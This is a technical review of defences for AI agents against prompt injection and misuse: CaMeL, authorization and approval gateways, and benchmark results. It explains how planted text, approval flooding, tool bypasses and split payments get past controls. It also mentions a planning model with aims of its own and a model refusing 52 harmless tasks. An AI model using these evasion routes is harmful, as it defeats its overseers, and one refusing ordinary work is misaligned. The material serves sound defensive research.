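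When a security claim names the attackers it covers, investigators may not be able to tell after a theft whether the claim was false. Under the 2025 version of ASL-3, a successful theft by a criminal group would have shown that the protection had failed, while a theft by a state programme that had singled out Anthropic would have been out of scope. Investigators may work out how the theft was done without learning who did it, and states have good reason to pose as criminals. A claim about methods, such as "no single employee can copy the weights", is easier to judge because the company's logs may be enough to show that it was false.

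RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* matches security controls to the attacks they reduce. For example, it recommends encryption and access controls against model theft. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its weights. But the recommendation does not specify how strong the whole defence has to be, so a well-funded attacker could still steal the weights from a company that has every recommended control in place.

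A promise to stop criminals also covers techniques they learn later, though the company still has to notice those techniques and strengthen its defences. An exclusion can also come to cover more attackers without anyone editing it. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that about ten non-state groups with state-level support could develop the most advanced attacks. OpenAI's highest tier of cyber risk describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If such models became widely available, many more groups could carry out the attacks that ASL-3 left out, and Anthropic would have to decide whether its exclusion still made sense.

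The two kinds of list work best together. RAND's table of scores has 38 vectors and five tiers, or 190 combinations. For each combination, a company could record whether it claims to stop the attack, along with its evidence and assumptions. The details would have to stay secret, as they do for the nuclear design basis threat, but the company could publish the tiers it claims to resist and let auditors test the individual vectors.

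## CaMeL and the testing of prompt-injection defences

As with model weights, a claim about methods is easier to judge than a claim about attackers. For prompt injection, a claim about methods might be that nothing in an incoming email can make the invoice company's agent take a step its user did not ask for. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and others published in 2025, is meant to make such a claim true. Most other defences are instead scored by the share of a fixed set of attacks that got past them.

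### Why models follow planted instructions

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A company's standing rules, a clerk's request and a supplier's email all end up in that sequence. Developers mark which part is which, but the markers are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them. The model has to judge by the content of the text, part of which the attacker writes. Bhattarai and Vu conclude in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) that training alone can't guarantee that a model will keep commands and data apart.

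Databases used to have a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the database could run part of that text as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this works because database commands have a formal grammar, which ordinary language lacks. An agent could read "Please use our new account number" as a fact for the clerk to check or as an order to obey.

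Bhattarai and Vu also offer a theorem that if a system separates commands from data only by their content, some attacker-written text will pass for a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. They only sketch the proof. The theorem rules out a guarantee of security, but it doesn't show that attacks often work, since a probability of one in a billion would satisfy it.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in which attacks on a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the last figure would have been about 99%. Some situations were therefore probably much harder to attack than others, but a fraudster can send a hundred emails at almost no cost.

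### How CaMeL pays an invoice

CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Brandt, a paper supplier. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
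2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves making sense of untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels.
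5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or refuses it.

For Brandt's invoice, the program might be:

```
order  = find_order("Brandt")
email  = read_latest_email("Brandt")
amount = quarantined_model("Find the invoice total", email)
request_payment(order.account, amount)
```

| Part of the plan | Origin | What planted text in the email can change |
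|---|---|---|
| The four steps | The clerk's request | Nothing |
| `order.account` | The company's order records | Nothing |
| `amount` | The email, through the quarantined model | The number |

If the email tells the agent to forward the company's contracts, the agent won't send them, because the planning model never reads the email and its plan has no step that sends mail. Text planted in the email could raise the payment amount, but the money would still go to Brandt's account on file, so a fraudster posing as Brandt would gain nothing.

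Separating the two models would not be enough if the plan also took the account number from the email. The agent would carry out exactly the steps the clerk wanted but pay the fraudster. The labels let the company prevent this with a policy that blocks any payment to an account number that came from an email.

### What the guarantee covers

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. An agent has it if its tool calls always stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, if the plan is to pay Brandt unless the email reports a delay, the sender of the email decides whether the agent pays. The full guarantee also requires the policies to hold for every tool call.

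In the earlier notation for a gate's claim, the set of attacks A contains any text someone could put in the untrusted data. Because this set is so wide, the claim depends heavily on its assumptions and exclusions.

| Status | In general | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Planted text that tries to add a step to the plan | An email asks the agent to forward contracts |
| Covered if a policy forbids it | Planted text that changes the inputs to a planned step | An email gives a new account number |
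| Assumption | The user's request is trustworthy | The clerk does not paste a supplier's text into the request |
| Assumption | Labels show where values really came from | Nobody has copied account numbers from emails into the order records |
| Assumption | The interpreter works and the policies say what the company wants | The payment policy covers refunds too |
| Out of scope | Harm through text alone | The agent gives the clerk a misleading summary of an email |
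| Residual risk | Leaks through how the program behaves | An outsider infers a secret without receiving it in a message |

Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign the labels, that is, how to decide what to trust at each point where data enters. They also note that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two leaks in their own design, of the kind in the table's last row, and described the design as vulnerable to them.

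The attackers in this threat list are outsiders who plant text. A planning model with aims of its own could write a harmful plan without reading any planted text, and only the policies would be there to block it. A company that wants to defend against its own agent therefore has to write the policies with that attacker in mind.

CaMeL's policies also examine one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement about the whole run, such as "every invoice on hold must eventually reach an employee". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that converts the plan into a simplified model of its possible runs and tests it against such rules before the agent calls any tool. If the plan fails, the planning model receives an example of what could go wrong and tries again. Because the check uses a simplified model, it may reject some safe plans.

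CaMeL also has a limit when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, that a hierarchy of agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if each agent has that integrity individually. Each agent treats the agent above it as a trusted user, but that agent may be passing on material from outside. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately and keeps the labels attached. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

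### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and others published in 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, banking, workplace chat and travel. Some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. As *PromptArmor* (2025) explains, AgentDojo compares the final state of the simulated environment with the expected one to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Each test therefore gives separate results for usefulness and security.

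Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports the same security result for CaMeL but much lower usefulness. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29.9% without one. SecureClaw completed 57% and 61%. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's released code to fit their test, so CaMeL's design may not explain the whole drop in usefulness from the earlier result.

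CaMeL's usefulness also depends on how well its tools are documented. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then read the output, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle the output before the tool runs. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the output format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these details, as CaMeL's creators had done, and consider this a modest one-time task. A test without these details would make CaMeL look less useful than it is.

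### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo's built-in attacks stay the same whatever defence they face, but real attackers can learn from failed attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which a program repeatedly revises after observing the results. With a small open model, several defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of the adaptive ones.

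Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that many defences for image-recognition systems did well against fixed attacks but failed in 2018 when researchers adapted the attacks to them. They cite earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Carlini and others, for the lesson that a good score against one fixed attack is weak evidence of robustness. In 2025, Nasr and others found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve published defences they tested against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

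Ma and colleagues state their attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge separately, which makes their results easier to interpret. The attacker wants the agent to do something it would not have done from the user's request alone. The attacker can write in at least one place the agent reads, try repeatedly and see which attempts succeed. They know the general types of defence in use, but not which one protects this agent.

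Even this fairly limited attacker made a large difference. PIGuard, a filter built to detect planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Of the five defences that kept the success of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, only Progent also withstood adaptive attacks. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, so it does not have to recognise planted text. An attacker who knew Progent was in use might still do better.

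*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, checking answers for known secrets is a narrower task than controlling an agent's payments.

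In Narisetty and colleagues' own test with a small open model, Progent reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They caution that they tried only one kind of adaptive attack, which may have been weak. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. More broadly, they complain that nobody has yet put CaMeL and similar systems through a standard, independent set of adaptive tests. For now, confidence in CaMeL's guarantee has to come mainly from the argument about its design, and the AgentDojo result is a useful check that the software works as designed.

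In their survey, Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 experimental studies. They found that only seven tested defences, and they did not count how many of those used adaptive attacks. Chu sorted threats into 28 categories by the part of the agent they affect and how long they take to develop, and found no published defence for seven of the categories. Researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven categories.

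A low attack success rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which measures how often a defence blocks harmless material or actions. A filter that deleted every incoming email would stop every attack sent by email, but it would also block every harmless message. *PromptArmor* reports a false-alarm rate for its filter, which let through none of AgentDojo's attacks. Baek and colleagues recommend that researchers report security together with usefulness, delays and the amount of human intervention. Narrow tests can also hide false alarms. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), nearly all the defences that had achieved near-perfect results on existing benchmarks struggled with more open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds while working.

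### Why a score is not a threat list

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. They paired every task in each setting with every attack goal in that setting, which gave

40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 cases.

With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models tested. But none succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL either. In both cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to 0.4%, assuming future attacks resemble those in the test.

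The two zeros support different claims. Unprotected GPT-5.5's zero shows that it resisted these particular attacks. The researchers warn against treating it as immune, since large-scale adaptive testing elsewhere had found successful attacks against every leading model examined. Multi-CaMeL's claim also covers attacks that nobody has written yet, so a single case of planted text adding a step to the plan while all the assumptions held would refute it. A new attack that fooled GPT-5.5 would not contradict its score, because the score comes with no specification of the attacks the model should resist. In the earlier coverage formula, GPT-5.5's score estimates *b* and leaves *c* unknown.

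Averages can also hide a weakness. When each agent had its own CaMeL protection but the links between them had none, attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time on average. But every successful attack exploited the same false assumption about messages between agents. An attacker who knew about this weakness would have no reason to try other methods, so the success rate in real use could be far higher. A threat list with a separate entry for messages between agents would have drawn attention to the weakness even if no attack in the sample had exploited it.

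*PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. Models may also react to features of the test itself. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, possibly because it associated the simulated environment with attacks. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with tests of agents that look for software flaws. As a benchmark gets older, its contents enter training data, and it lacks new kinds of attack. They suggest updating benchmarks regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

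Researchers can make a score more informative by saying what it covers. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends that they report which attack techniques they tried and give results for each class.

### The cost in usefulness

A company could still object that CaMeL makes its agent worse at its job. In a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Protecting the links between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points. *ToolFence* (2026), which describes a competing defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt changes. CaMeL also needs policies suited to each setting, and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) omits it from one comparison partly because CaMeL's policies were too specific to carry over.

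The loss in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, individual CaMeL reduced task completion by 13.4 points, and protecting the links reduced it by only another 0.85. The trend is not perfectly regular and rests on only five models, but it makes sense because much of the difficulty lies in writing a complete program in advance, and stronger models are better programmers.

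Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose each task the agent fails to complete costs the invoice company 5 euros of a clerk's time. A fall in the completion rate from 84% to 77% then costs 0.07 × 5 = 0.35 euros per task. If a successful attack costs 480 euros, CaMeL breaks even by preventing one attack in about every 1,400 tasks, leaving aside the extra cost of running the models. If the completion rate fell by 50 points, CaMeL would have to prevent one in about every 190. An agent that only summarises newsletters could do much less harm, most of it outside CaMeL's scope.

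Some of the usefulness that CaMeL gives up depends on the same freedom that attackers exploit. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. "Pay Brandt 480 euros" specifies everything, "Pay Brandt's invoice" leaves the amount to the email, and "Deal with Brandt's email" leaves even the action to the sender. Attacks succeeded much more often on tasks like the last one. CaMeL handles such requests badly because its planning model can't choose the steps without knowing what the email says. An undefended agent can read the email and then choose, but this lets the sender influence the choice.

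People do want help with such requests, so telling them to be more precise is not enough. The company can keep the strict design for payments and let a separate agent, with no access to money or confidential files, handle open-ended mail. This separation does not help when an email has to lead to a payment nobody planned. CaMeL can then prompt the user for approval, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that attackers can try to deceive the user too, and that people who receive many approval requests grow tired of checking them.

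## Authorization and approval gates for AI agents

CaMeL keeps track of where data came from, but a request can also be wrong because of who made it. If an intern asks the invoice agent to pay Brandt, the intern may have no right to order payments, even though nobody has planted any text. An authorization gate checks whether a particular person may have the agent carry out a particular action. An approval gate sends the decision to a person, usually through a message on their phone or screen. Both are forms of the reference monitor, so the agent must not be able to tamper with or bypass them.

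### One payment through aiAuthZ

Many agents rely on the language model to work out who is asking and what that person may do. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves both decisions to a gateway on a separate computer. The agent has no credentials for that computer, so it can send requests but can't read or change the gateway's rules.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay Brandt 300 euros. The payment would go through these steps:

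1. The clerk's software signs the message with a secret key that only the clerk and the gateway hold. The signature covers the clerk's identity, the session, the text, the time and a random number that the software uses only once.
2. The gateway checks the signature and, by default, accepts it for only five minutes. It also rejects any random number it has seen before, so nobody can record the message and send it again. It then registers the clerk as the session's active user.
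3. The agent reads the message and requests the payment, quoting the message's identifier.
4. The gateway looks up the active user and ignores anything the agent claims about who is asking. It checks whether the clerk's role may use the payment tool, whether the rules allow this payee, and whether the agent has used the tool too often. It refuses any tool that the rules don't mention.
5. The gateway logs its decision and answers "allow" or "deny" before any money moves. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to an old entry is detectable.

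By default, the gateway only gives this answer and the agent's own software carries out the payment, so the agent can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala tried two agent programs with their built-in tools still switched on, the model used those tools without consulting the gateway. The gateway has three safeguards against this, which the company must turn on: a program that looks for such overlapping tools, a network setup that makes the gateway the agent's only way out, and an option for the gateway to keep the company's passwords itself. With that last option, the gateway adds a password to a request only after allowing it, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no password to use.

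### What aiAuthZ claims to stop

The trust boundary separates the gateway from everything on the agent's side, including the model, the text it reads and the requests it makes. Kodathala assumes an attacker who can give the model any text, including messages from colleagues and other agents.

Most attacks on the threat list are forms of impersonation, such as forging a user's signature, resending an old message or taking over another user's session. The list also includes attempts to change the rules from the agent's computer and, in a limited sense, prompt injection. An email can still fool the model, but any action the model then requests must be one the active user is allowed to take.

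How much this helps depends on who the active user is. If an intern writes to the agent and claims that the finance director has approved a payment, the gateway treats the request as the intern's. If a fraudster plants text in an email that the agent reads for the clerk, any request that results has the clerk's full authority. Only the rules about details such as payees, file locations and web addresses can stop it.

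Kodathala puts several things out of scope. The gateway doesn't prevent anyone from deceiving the model, and it doesn't stop an owner from ordering something destructive that owners are allowed to do. It doesn't detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls, such as the four 500-euro payments described earlier that got around the approval rule. The claim also assumes that users keep their keys secret and that nobody has broken into the gateway.

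### What the tests add

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model ran each scenario five times and failed if it made a dangerous request in any run. Claude Fable 5 resisted all eight scenarios, while two other models resisted only three. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, resisted four. The gateway let no dangerous requests through and added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

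The zero follows almost directly from the setup. Every scenario needed a tool reserved for owners, and Kodathala had told the gateway that the caller was not an owner. Kodathala acknowledges that the denials are therefore unsurprising. The result does show that, for these requests, the company's choice of model no longer affected what reached the tools.

A second test better shows the value of checking identity. Kodathala compared the full design with two simpler versions on nine attacks from the same study. The full design stopped all nine. A version that checked only the details of each request stopped four, because it couldn't distinguish an owner from an impostor using the same tool. A version that carried proof of delegated authority but had no rules about request details stopped none. Kodathala wrote the simpler versions to imitate two published systems, so the scores show what each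 part contributes but do not measure those systems.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven requests that would have served the attacker. It did this by checking payees against a list of known ones. Identity checks added nothing because the planted text acted with the user's own authority. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. A drop that large from one payment implies a test with only about five tasks, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. Neither of the two models tested had let any attack succeed without the gateway, so in this test it reduced usefulness without preventing a measured loss.

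### Six threats and the confused deputy

aiAuthZ concentrates on impersonation, but an agent can misuse authority in other ways. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and set out six threats. One of them, the confused deputy, is a long-standing problem in computer security. A deputy is a program that acts for others with authority of its own. It becomes confused when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them.

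The invoice agent could easily become a confused deputy, because it can open the company's contracts folder and suppliers can't. If a supplier emails the agent to ask for a competitor's price agreement and the agent attaches it, checking the agent's identity more carefully would not have helped, because the file server received a valid request from an authorised program.

One remedy is to limit each request to what everyone behind it may do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the rights along the chain of delegation. If a clerk gives a task to the invoice agent, which passes part of it to a helper agent, the helper's rights are

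R = R_clerk ∩ R_agent ∩ R_helper.

Suppose the clerk may read invoices and request payments, the agent may do both and also install software, and the helper may read invoices and install software. The intersection of their permissions contains only reading invoices. The helper therefore can't install software for the clerk, because the clerk isn't allowed to, and it can't request payments just because the agent it works for can.

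The intersection does not help with the supplier's email, because the supplier is not in the chain. The clerk told the agent to deal with the mail, so the request runs with the clerk's rights. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the gate to check both who delegated the authority and where the text behind the request came from. CaMeL's labels show where the text came from.

The table applies the six threats to the invoice company and matches each with a control from this literature.

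| Threat | Example | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized invocation: using a tool without sufficient authority | An intern has the agent make a payment | Check the sender and their role for every request | Stolen keys, and tools that go around the gate |
| Privilege escalation: authority grows as agents pass it on | A helper that should summarise invoices gains the right to pay them | Take the intersection of rights along the chain | Rights that everyone in the chain has but the task doesn't need |
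| Confused deputy: a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it | A supplier obtains a competitor's contract through the agent | Limit the request to the rights of the person behind it | Requests that seem to come from the clerk but started with an outsider |
| Prompt injection: untrusted text overrides the user's instructions | An email leads the agent to pay a new account | Allow payments only to known accounts | False invoices from known suppliers |
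| Data exfiltration: combining permission to read with a way to send | The agent reads the salary file and emails its contents | Block outgoing mail once the agent has read confidential data | Data that nobody marked as confidential, and harmless mail that the rule blocks |
| Audit failure: nobody can trace an action to a person, a rule and a decision | The log records only that "the agent" paid | Record the user, rule and decision in a linked log | An attacker who rewrites the whole log, unless someone keeps a fingerprint of it elsewhere |

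The papers disagree about who has to deal with exfiltration. Kodathala puts harmful combinations of permitted calls out of scope. Tallam lists them as a threat and counters them with rules that depend on what the agent has already done in the session. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such combinations and enforcement while the agent is running as the field's two main unresolved gaps. Tallam's rules work only for combinations that someone has thought to forbid, and the evidence for them so far comes from tests of the decision-making software alone, not of a complete system or a live agent.

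Existing permissions are also too broad for many tasks. OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to an account, can grant an agent permission to send email, but that permission usually doesn't specify the recipients or the purpose. A user who writes "summarize and send the report" states a goal and leaves the details to the agent. Surapani and colleagues want an explicit record of what the user has delegated. For Brandt's invoice, the record might allow one payment of up to 500 euros, today only, to the account on file, with no help from other agents. Someone still has to translate the clerk's request into those limits, and if the model does it, an attacker who fools the model can cause it to choose the wrong ones.

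### What an approval has to guarantee

When the rules don't determine whether to allow a request, many systems ask a person to decide. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. A non-owner had requested the reset, and the same person answered both times. The approval step worked as designed, but it allowed someone other than the owner to answer.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, treat the approval step as a target for attack. They assume the agent is fully hostile. It chooses every request and every word of explanation, asks as often as it likes, changes details after an approval, and impersonates the owner wherever it can post messages. The owner is honest but may not be paying attention. The gateway and the owner's phone are trusted. The threat model excludes a compromised phone and an owner who knowingly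 approves something harmful.

The standard requires that control of the agent not be enough to produce an approval, and that the approval apply to exactly the action that runs. These two requirements break down into seven properties.

| Property | What it requires | An approval that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, cover up or reuse the approval | "Reply yes to continue" in the agent's own chat |
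| Binding | The action that runs is the one the owner approved | A one-time code that works for any request |
| Single use | The approval expires and works only once | Approval of a whole session |
| Trusted display | Trusted software describes the request and marks the agent's own explanation as untrusted | A message on the owner's phone that the agent wrote |
| Proof | An outsider can verify that the owner's device signed for this action | An unsigned click on the agent's computer |
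| Limited scope | "Allow similar requests" covers only the details the owner agreed to leave open | A standing permission that also works for a new recipient |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot get approval by asking again and again | A queue with no limit on requests |

The binding requirement resembles a European rule for online payments. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A thief therefore can't take a code issued for a 20-euro payment to a grocer and use it to send 2,000 euros to someone else.

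For an agent that only makes payments, the European rule covers most of what matters. An email can also do harm through its text, its attachments or an extra recipient. In one simulation, 20% of attacks got through when the approval screen showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed the whole request. Neither screen would help if the invoice was false but displayed accurately.

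To test these ideas, the researchers built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up). If the agent requests a payment of 2,000 euros to Brandt, the gateway writes a standard description of it, Δ, with the tool, payee, amount and all other details. It then computes

h = H(Δ),

where H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The gateway shows the request on the owner's phone, using Δ and not the agent's description. If the owner approves, the phone signs a value that includes h, the number of the approval and a fresh random number. The gateway then carries out the stored Δ. If the agent comes back with a different amount, the fingerprints don't match and nothing runs.

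A software-assisted proof shows that this binding holds under three assumptions: the owner decides from the trusted part of the screen, only the owner can register the first phone, and an honest page displays the request. The software found an attack when any one of these was removed. The first assumption is about people, so no proof can establish it.

The paper also examines how ten existing agent toolkits handle approvals. Of the eight that could be measured for binding, four let someone change the action after it was approved. None of the seven that could be measured for flooding limited the number of requests within one run. The standard "pause for approval" step in one of these toolkits may therefore stop a careless agent but not a hostile one.

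### Approval tests without people

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attacks from AgentDojo. Programs simulated the owner, with different kinds of carelessness built in.

| Protection | Simulated owner | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, against changes or reuse after approval | Misses some differences | 100% | 0% |
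| Trusted display, against a lying agent | Compares the whole screen with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Trusted display, against a lying agent | Believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54% |
| Limits on flooding | Misses some differences | 100% | 45–60% |

In the trusted-display rows, protection depended heavily on whether the owner believed the agent's explanation. If the owner did, the trusted screen helped only after the researchers removed the explanation, which brought the attack success rate down to 5%. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's computer. This is weak evidence against using a phone, because the attacks in the test never took over the computer's screen.

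The researchers have no data on human subjects and make no claim about how often people catch attacks. The 3% comes from a simulated owner who compares every detail perfectly, whom they describe as better than any person. The other simulated owners miss differences at rates the researchers assumed. The binding results are more reliable because they depend mostly on what the gateway does after the owner answers.

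Flooding is hard to stop. Suppose an owner approves 30% of requests without reading them, and ASU blocks the agent after three refusals. A hostile agent then has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of getting an approval before it is blocked. Blocking it after one refusal would reduce this to 30%, but a single mistaken request would then stop an honest agent's work.

Some companies let a second language model approve requests instead of a person. Fifteen models tested in this role refused 30% of attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because they flagged placeholder text in the test messages as suspicious. Without those cases, the share would have been 2%. A company could use these models as approvers, unlike the simulated owners, but the test covered only 23 attack examples, none designed to fool the approving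 model.

Approval also doesn't stop actions the rules already allow, such as paying the false invoice for 480 euros, which never reaches the owner's phone. ASU's default rules reduce this problem by requiring a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, which would catch an invoice split into several quick payments. An agent that spread the payments over a week could still stay within those limits.

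### Testing the gate without the model

If a model refuses to attack, a test can't establish whether the gate would have stopped an attack. This happened in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), where three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused every harmful task whether or not the gate was on.

Fokou's assume-compromise evaluation removes the model from the test. A program sends harmful requests straight to the gate, as a completely compromised agent might. Shah and colleagues' control evaluations have a similar purpose, but they use a model prompted or retrained to attack. Fokou's method takes fewer resources, and a model's good behaviour can't distort the result.

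The gate in question belongs to OpenParallax, an agent for personal computers. The model runs in a separate process that can propose actions but not carry them out. Each proposal goes through up to four stages of checking:

1. Fixed rules allow or block actions by type and target.
2. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier look for signs of an attack.
3. A different language model judges unclear cases, up to 100 times a day by default. It receives the proposed action but not the conversation.
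4. A person decides what is still unclear, and the gate refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes.

Fokou sent 280 attacks and 50 legitimate requests through this process in two setups. In the default setup, the classifier skipped seven types of action, such as sending email and writing files, and left them to the language model.

| Setup | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
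|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 of 280 | Not tested |
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The three successful attacks were ambiguous actions that the language model judged harmless. The model could not see the conversation, which protected it from manipulation but left it without the context it needed. Fokou's general claim is that "a fully compromised agent cannot cause any harmful effect" on the computer. The three attacks disprove that claim for the default setup, though the gate stopped nearly everything in the test.

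The gate blocked none of the 50 legitimate requests, but by the 3/n rule its true error rate could still be up to about 6%. At that rate, an agent that made 200 legitimate requests a day would have 12 of them blocked. The maximum-security setup, at its 36% rate, would block 72, and many users would turn the gate off.

A more serious weakness is that the attack scores partly measure how well the repaired rules fit attacks Fokou already knew about. Early tests revealed gaps in the rules, and Fokou closed them with new rules and 17 more attack patterns before recording the published results. Repairing gaps is the right response to a test, but a new set of attacks, preferably from someone who had not seen the rules, would give a better estimate.

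The method also has limits that adding more attacks of the same kind would not fix. The requests come from a prepared list, so they can't be changed in response to a refusal by the gate. The list contains only attacks its author could think of, while a control evaluation uses the model's own skill and can therefore find new ones.

Sending requests directly to the gate also assumes that the agent can't bypass it. OpenParallax checks this separately at startup by trying a few actions that the isolation should prevent, and it doesn't run if any of them succeeds. These checks can reveal a badly configured system but can't show that every route around the gate is closed. The evaluation also can't measure how often a real model would attempt an attack, which the company needs to know to estimate its losses. When the gate refers a request to a person, Fokou simulated the answers, so the test provides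 no evidence about how carefully people would review requests.

### When someone controls the gate

All of these designs treat the gate as trustworthy. Their assumptions differ mainly in how much an attacker would gain by taking it over.

| Design | What it trusts | If an attacker takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | The gateway's computer and the keys stored there | The design fails, and the attacker can forge messages from any user |
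| ASU | The gateway, the owner's phone and the key on it | The gateway could act without approval but could not sign for the phone |
| Tallam's architecture | The component that makes all the decisions | Outside the listed threats |
| OpenParallax | The program that checks and carries out actions | The whole security model fails |

The first two rows differ in who holds the signing key. In aiAuthZ, the gateway and the user share a secret key, so either can produce a valid signature. If a payment is later disputed, the log can't prove to an outsider that the clerk asked for it. In ASU, the signing key stays on the phone, and the gateway has only a public key for checking signatures. A compromised ASU gateway could still show the owner one request and have the phone sign another, because the phone's signing function doesn't display what it signs.

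A small gateway is easier to protect than a language model that reads strangers' email, but relying on the gateway also makes it a more valuable target. aiAuthZ moves the company's passwords from the agent's computer to the gateway, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway can get all of them at once. This adds a branch to the attack tree, much as the server for approved packages did.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes an independent gate that stops an AI system from acting outside limits set in advance. The paper requires the threat model to state whether an attacker can compromise the gate, the key that signs its rules, a privileged operator, the core of the operating system or an outside service. It offers no unconditional guarantee if the gate or the root of the signing system is compromised. The paper is purely conceptual, with no working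 system or test results, but its requirement is useful because these compromises have very different consequences. An attacker who steals a clerk's key can do only what the clerk may do, while one who steals the key that signs the rules can permit anything, and a correctly working gate will enforce the new rules.

The company can also arrange its gates so that one break-in isn't enough. If the payment service enforces the 500-euro limit on its own computer, an attacker who controls the authorization gateway still can't make a larger payment without approval. For larger payments, the payment service could check the signature from the owner's phone itself instead of relying on the gateway's check, so the attacker would also have to deceive the owner. This works only if different people administer the two systems with different passwords, since one stolen administrator account could otherwise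 give an attacker access to both.

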